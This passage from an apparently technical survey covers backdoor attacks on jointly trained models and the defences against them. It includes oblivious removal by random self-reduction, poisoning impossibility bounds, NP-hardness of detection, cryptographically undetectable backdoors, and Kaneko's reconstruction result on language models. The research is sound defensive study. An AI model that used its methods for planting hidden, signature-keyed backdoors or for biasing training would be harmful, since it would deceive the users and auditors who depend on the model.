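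Forget-Me-Not is an attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning. With eight attackers and plain averaging, clipped fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 95.5% to 35.7%. These results against unusually strong attackers are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks tested, and the theory does not give values for $D_1$ or $D_2$ that a server could check.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

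*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Its method only queries the model and never examines the model's parameters.

The idea comes from an older technique called random self-reduction. Alam and Saalmann (2026) illustrate it with a faulty calculator in *Lecture 17*, their notes on an MIT lecture by one of the paper's co-authors. Suppose the calculator gives wrong answers to a few sums that an attacker chose. To add 38 and 57, the user draws a random number, say 12, and enters 50 + 45 instead. After repeating this with other random numbers, the user takes the most common answer. The attacker cannot prepare for the sums because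 it does not know the random numbers.

The same can work for a model whose correct output is a linear function of $n$ input features. Let $x^*$ be the input the user cares about, which may contain a trigger. The user picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from it on the same side, and queries the model there. If the outputs are $y_1$ and $y_2$, a straight line through them gives the value at $x^*$:

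$$y^*=\frac{r_2y_1-r_1y_2}{r_2-r_1}.$$

With outputs of 5.0 at distance 2 and 6.5 at distance 3, the answer is (15 − 13)/1 = 2. The model's output at $x^*$ has no effect. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few bad outputs do not corrupt the result.

The points are hard to choose because the model is accurate on most inputs drawn from the honest distribution, so each point, taken alone, must look like a draw from it. Suppose honest inputs are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 and $x^*$ is at its centre. In 100 dimensions, almost all of the ball's volume is near its surface, and a random input lies within half the radius of the centre with probability $2^{-100}$. A point drawn uniformly along the line would lie in that inner region half the time, and the attacker could corrupt every output there without affecting test accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues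 prove that the user can draw points with the right distribution, which for a ball in $n$ dimensions has density $nr^{n-1}$ at distance $r$ from the centre.

This reduces precision, because both points are then usually far from $x^*$ and close to each other. At distances of 0.98 and 0.99, errors of 0.001 in opposite directions change the answer by almost 0.2. In general, the error in the answer grows in proportion to $n$.

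### Where the theorems hold

All the theorems assume that the correct labels are close to a function of a known kind and that inputs follow a known distribution. The linear and polynomial results assume that inputs are uniform over a bounded convex set.

| Correct labels are close to | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| A linear function | An answer within $\delta$ of the clean one, if the model is usually accurate to $\delta/20n$ |
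| A linear function plus independent random noise | An answer within $\delta/n^{1/10}$, and correct on average, if the model is usually accurate to $\delta/n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | An answer whose error is at most $O(nd^2)^d$ times the model's usual error |
| A Boolean function with no small non-zero Fourier coefficients | A complete new model, distributed almost exactly like a clean one |

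The Boolean result assumes that inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, each recording whether a particular subset of the bits contains an odd number of −1s, and the weights are called Fourier coefficients. If the correct function has only large non-zero weights, any accurate model must contain the same parities, whatever else an attacker has added. A known algorithm lists them by querying the model, and the user then estimates their weights from clean examples. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of $n$, this takes polynomial time, while the best known method of learning from examples alone takes longer.

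The guarantee holds for every $x^*$ in the set and every backdoor, regardless of how many participants are malicious, even if they are the majority. It requires only that the model be accurate on average, which the user can confirm with a modest number of clean test examples. An attacker cannot defeat this defence by corrupting all the inputs near $x^*$, as it can with defences that add noise to the input, because the queries are usually far from $x^*$.

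### What a jointly trained network would need

A photograph classifier meets almost none of these conditions. Points on a line through two photographs are blends or exaggerations of them, not photographs, so good test accuracy does not show how the model labels them. No known formula links the label of one photograph to the labels of others chosen at random. Even with such a formula, the required precision would be a problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an answer within 0.5 would require a model usually accurate to about 0.000008.

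The theorem does not apply to a trigger that moves an input outside the region that honest data fill. Honest inputs to the two-weight classifier all have $x_2=0$, so the triggered input (2, 1) is outside that region, and no line through it stays within the region. To cover such triggers, the user would have to add the triggered inputs to the theorem's set of inputs and check the model's accuracy over the whole set, which requires correct labels for inputs that no honest participant produces.

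In a federation, the clean examples would also have to come from someone the user trusts and represent all the participants, whose data may differ greatly. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Alam and Saalmann list open questions including what mathematical structure such a defence needs, whether it can be combined with noise-based smoothing, and whether natural language has any useful form of random self-reduction.

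## Impossibility and hardness results

Every defence so far depends on some assumption, such as a limit on the number of malicious participants or a supply of clean data. Theorists have shown that no defence can work without assumptions. Some of their theorems show that malicious participants can bias any training protocol, and others show that no efficient test finds every backdoor in a finished model. None of these results rules out the certificates that voting provides, but one limits how often such a certificate can hold.

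### A small bias in every protocol

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove a bound that applies to every way of training a model together. Take any bad property of the final model, for instance that it misreads one particular stop sign. Honest participants draw their data at random, so an honest run has some probability $\mu$ of producing such a model. In every protocol, some set of $f$ of the $n$ participants can raise this probability to at least

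$$\mu^{1-f/n}.$$

| Probability in honest training | 1% of participants malicious | 10% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.025% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof treats training as a coin flip that comes up heads when the model has the bad property. Cryptographers had already studied how far dishonest parties can bias a coin that several parties flip together, and Ben-Or and Linial found the same bound for that problem in 1989. The attacker does not need to know how the protocol works internally. On a malicious participant's turn, the attacker draws an ordinary example and simulates the rest of training with random data for everyone else. If the simulated model has the bad property, the participant sends the example. Otherwise, the attacker draws another example and repeats the simulation.

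To see where the exponent comes from, suppose first that the attacker controls every participant. Every run then ends in a bad model, and each sequence of messages that leads to one is $1/\mu$ times as likely as in honest training. This factor is a product with one term per message. An attacker who controls only some participants gets only the terms for the messages those participants send. If $f$ participants are chosen at random, the attacker controls each message with probability $f/n$, so the geometric mean of the factor over all such sets is $(1/\mu)^{f/n}$, and the arithmetic mean is at least as large. The bad sequences had a total probability of $\mu$ in honest training, so their total probability under attack, averaged over sets of $f$ participants, is at least $\mu\cdot\mu^{-f/n}$. For some set, the probability must be at least this high.

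A small example shows that no larger bound holds for all protocols. Two participants each send a random digit, and the result is bad only if both send a 7, which happens 1% of the time. If one of them is malicious, its best attack is to always send a 7, which raises the probability to 10%.

An earlier version, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), claimed a much stronger bound. By its formula, a tenth of the participants could raise 1% to 10.9%. The last step of that proof reverses an inequality, and the published version gives the weaker bound.

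An attacker with limited computing time stops after a set number of draws and then sends an ordinary example, which lowers its probability of success by at most a small $\varepsilon$. The running time is polynomial in the length of the protocol and $1/\varepsilon$, but the polynomial is large. For $\mu$ = 1%, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 percentage points and 1,000 messages, the upper bound in the proof is about two trillion simulated training runs per message, though a typical message would need far fewer. The attacker must also be able to draw examples like those of every honest participant. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where security is defined against an attacker who has everything that might leak. The attack also works under secure aggregation, because the attacker needs to see only the shared model.

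The bound is weak partly because the malicious participants send only correctly labelled examples that they might have had anyway. A real backdoor attacker uses false labels and can do far better against a particular protocol. But the bound must hold for every protocol, including the best-defended one, and it guarantees the attacker nothing if honest training never produces the bad property. A second theorem, about the average error over all inputs, is weaker still. It guarantees a rise of at least $\frac{f}{2n}\nu$, where $\nu$ is the variance of the error between honest runs. If the error has a standard deviation of one percentage point, an attacker who controls half of the participants is guaranteed a rise of only 0.0025 percentage points.

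The theorem does limit how often a defence can certify a correct label. If a run gives the correct label with a certificate against $f$ participants, no $f$ participants could have made that run give a wrong one. The share of such runs therefore cannot exceed $1-\mu^{1-f/n}$. If honest training misreads a sign 1% of the time ($\mu = 0.01$) and a tenth of the participants are malicious, the ceiling is 98.4%. A defence can get close to full protection only where honest training is stable enough to make $\mu$ tiny, and a wide lead in a vote is one indication of that stability.

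### Spare capacity in the model

A reliable backdoor requires a model with spare capacity to learn a second task. Manoj and Blum measure this with memorization capacity. The two-weight classifier from earlier, which labels an input by the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, shows how poisoned data use that spare capacity.

Honest inputs all have $x_2=0$ and $x_1$ between −2 and 2, and the correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The attacker adds one example, (2, 1), with a negative label. To fit the clean examples, the learner needs $w_1>0$. To fit the poisoned one as well, it needs

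$$2w_1+w_2<0.$$

For any other honest input with the trigger $x_2=1$, the sum $w_1x_1+w_2$ is at most $2w_1+w_2$, so it is negative too. One poisoned example therefore puts the backdoor in every model that fits the data perfectly. If the data left a third feature unused, the attacker could use it for a second backdoor that turns negative labels positive. In general, a capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

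A learner can have spare capacity even when the honest data leave no direction unused. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes twice across that range. A learner that allows up to ten changes has eight left over. Giving a single point the wrong label takes two changes, one to switch the label and one to switch it back, so the attacker can choose the labels of at least four points. The honest data cover the whole range, but each single point has probability zero, so the model's accuracy does not change.

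A trainer could avoid this by using a model with no spare capacity, but would need to know in advance how complex the task is. The theorem also assumes a learner that fits all the training data together, so it does not cover voting, where a model trained on a group without the attacker never has to fit the point (2, 1).

For learners that pool the data, Manoj and Blum show that resisting backdoors is nearly equivalent to filtering out poisoned examples. If at most a third of the examples are poisoned, an algorithm that removes enough of them also yields a classifier that resists every trigger in a known set. Conversely, a learner that resists such triggers can serve as a filter if at most a sixth of the data are poisoned. For instance, one could train it on half of the data and delete the examples in the other half whose labels differ from its predictions. A server in ordinary federated learning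 cannot filter examples this way because it does not see the clients' data.

They also extend the method of detecting poisoned data by a learner's failure to fit it beyond linear classifiers. For this they use adversarial training, in which the learner fits each example under every allowed trigger. In their trials on MNIST, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and classifiers that reached a low loss also resisted triggers in testing.

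### Triggers that could be natural features

Both results assume that the learner knows which triggers are possible and that no trigger changes an input's correct label. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data.

Suppose 1% of the photographs in a training set show signs with yellow squares, all labelled as speed-limit signs. An attacker may have added them, or a town may mark its speed-limit signs this way. An algorithm that learns what signs mean only from these labels must treat both cases alike. The lower bounds for heterogeneous data use the same ambiguity, since a participant with unusual data may be either honest or an attacker.

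Filtering methods try to tell poisoned examples from genuine ones by assuming something about the poisoned ones. Manoj and Blum describe two such methods. Spectral signatures looks for outliers in a network's internal representation of the data, assuming that poisoned examples stand out in a few directions. Iterative trimmed loss minimization repeatedly trains on the examples with the lowest loss, assuming that poisoned ones are harder to fit. Rare but genuine examples can have either property, so these filters may also delete the town's photographs.

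Voting does not need to settle whether the feature is genuine, because it limits the influence of any $f$ participants, honest or malicious.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Ordinary inputs can also serve as triggers if a network is sensitive enough to small changes in them. Wang and colleagues prove that if small changes to some inputs would produce the attacker's labels, a limited change to the network's weights can produce the same labels on the unchanged inputs. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks whose weight matrices have norm at most 1.

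Pick a layer and write down the values that enter it for each honest example and for each of the attacker's $k$ inputs. These form the rows of a matrix, whose smallest singular value is $\rho$. If the rows are linearly independent and a change shorter than $\varepsilon$ is enough to fool the network on each of the $k$ inputs, then there is a backdoored network that differs only in this layer, by at most

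$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}.$$

The new weights must make the layer produce exactly what it did before on honest examples and, on the attacker's inputs, what the old layer would have produced for the altered versions. These requirements are linear equations with a common solution, because the rows are independent. Since the layers do not magnify changes, the outputs for the attacker's inputs need to move by at most $\varepsilon$ each. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, 25 inputs and $\rho=1$, the weights change by at most 0.5.

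When the network represents an honest example and one of the attacker's inputs almost identically, $\rho$ is small and the bound is weak. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that a backdoor close to honest data requires a large change to the model. This is partly why they use rare inputs in the edge-case attacks.

The assumption of independent rows is demanding because it requires a layer at least as wide as the number of examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this means more than 50,000 units. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that malicious participants could steer training towards them.

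Wang and colleagues conclude that eliminating backdoors requires first solving the problem of adversarial examples. This conclusion seems right for a defence that must leave no backdoored network nearby. It does not apply to voting certificates, which can hold even if every model in the vote is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### The difficulty of detection

Wang and colleagues show that a server cannot, in general, rely on a complete test of the finished model to detect an attack after training. Given a ReLU network and a description of the correct labelling function, deciding whether the two agree on all inputs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

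The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. One can build a network that outputs zero except near inputs that encode a satisfying combination, so anyone who could check whether such a network always outputs zero could solve 3-SAT. This result concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary networks may be easier to check. The test is also stricter than a user needs, since it would flag every non-malicious error as a difference.

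A second construction defeats searches that follow gradients. If the backdoor occupies a tiny region and the network is correct everywhere else, the gradients outside that region contain no information about its location. In 100 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.1 fills $10^{-100}$ of the unit cube, so a trillion random starting points would almost certainly all miss it. Trigger inversion avoids this problem by assuming that the trigger is a small pattern that works on many images. Such a trigger affects a much larger set of inputs, so it is easier to find.

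These hardness results leave open whether an attacker can make a backdoor that is hard to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker who does the training can. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

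Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its output if the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which it differs from the original. Even someone who has seen triggered applications cannot make a new one. The company can add this backdoor to any model without the training data, but a tester who reads the model's parameters might notice the added signature check.

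The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes many random functions of the input and learns how to combine them. The company runs the method faithfully on the bank's data but chooses the random numbers itself. To distinguish these numbers from genuine ones, a tester would have to solve a problem that is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

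One consequence for robustness certificates is that even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a backdoored version could have one near every input. No efficient test of the classifier would distinguish the two versions.

A user can still prevent or weaken a backdoor that no test can find. A proof of training works if the random numbers come from the user, or from several servers that generate them jointly and include at least one honest server. Adding noise to each input works if the user knows how much a trigger can change the input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger trigger. Fine-tuning is less promising because the signature backdoor survives gradient descent. The removal method based on random self-reduction also works without detecting the backdoor, but only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure.

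### Why a participant has less power than the trainer

A participant in joint training usually chooses neither the architecture nor the random numbers, and one that can only poison data also has no direct control over the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably not produce undetectable backdoors, because spectral methods can find traces of it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on keeping a backdoor's trigger rule secret. This rule decides whether an input is a trigger, and may be as simple as checking for one word or as complex as recognising a writing style. If the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model must have learned it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can run the same training and get a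 model that recognises triggers equally well. If the attacker's backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect about the same rates.

Any rule that an attacker can plant through training is therefore one that the defender can also learn and reconstruct. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction both worked when the key was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when finding the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

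However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs and may have none until someone uses the backdoor. Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. For moderately complex rules, the defender could get usable labels from an existing trigger inversion method, but then needed more examples than with exact labels. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor.

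The theorem does not cover backdoors planted through the weights or the randomness used in training. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built such a backdoor directly into a model's weights, and Christiano and colleagues (2025), who showed that an attacker who chooses the function a model computes can plant backdoors that no defence can counter. Under plain averaging, a Byzantine participant can come close to this level of control by replacing the shared model with one it has constructed, though the architecture is fixed and later honest rounds may undo its changes.

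A proof of training removes that option, as does a trainer that computes every update itself from uploaded examples. The participant can still use its secret key to choose inputs as well as labels. Kaneko's theorem does not cover inputs optimised in this way if their distribution differs from that of the inputs on which the backdoor must later work, so it does not settle how well such an attack could be hidden.
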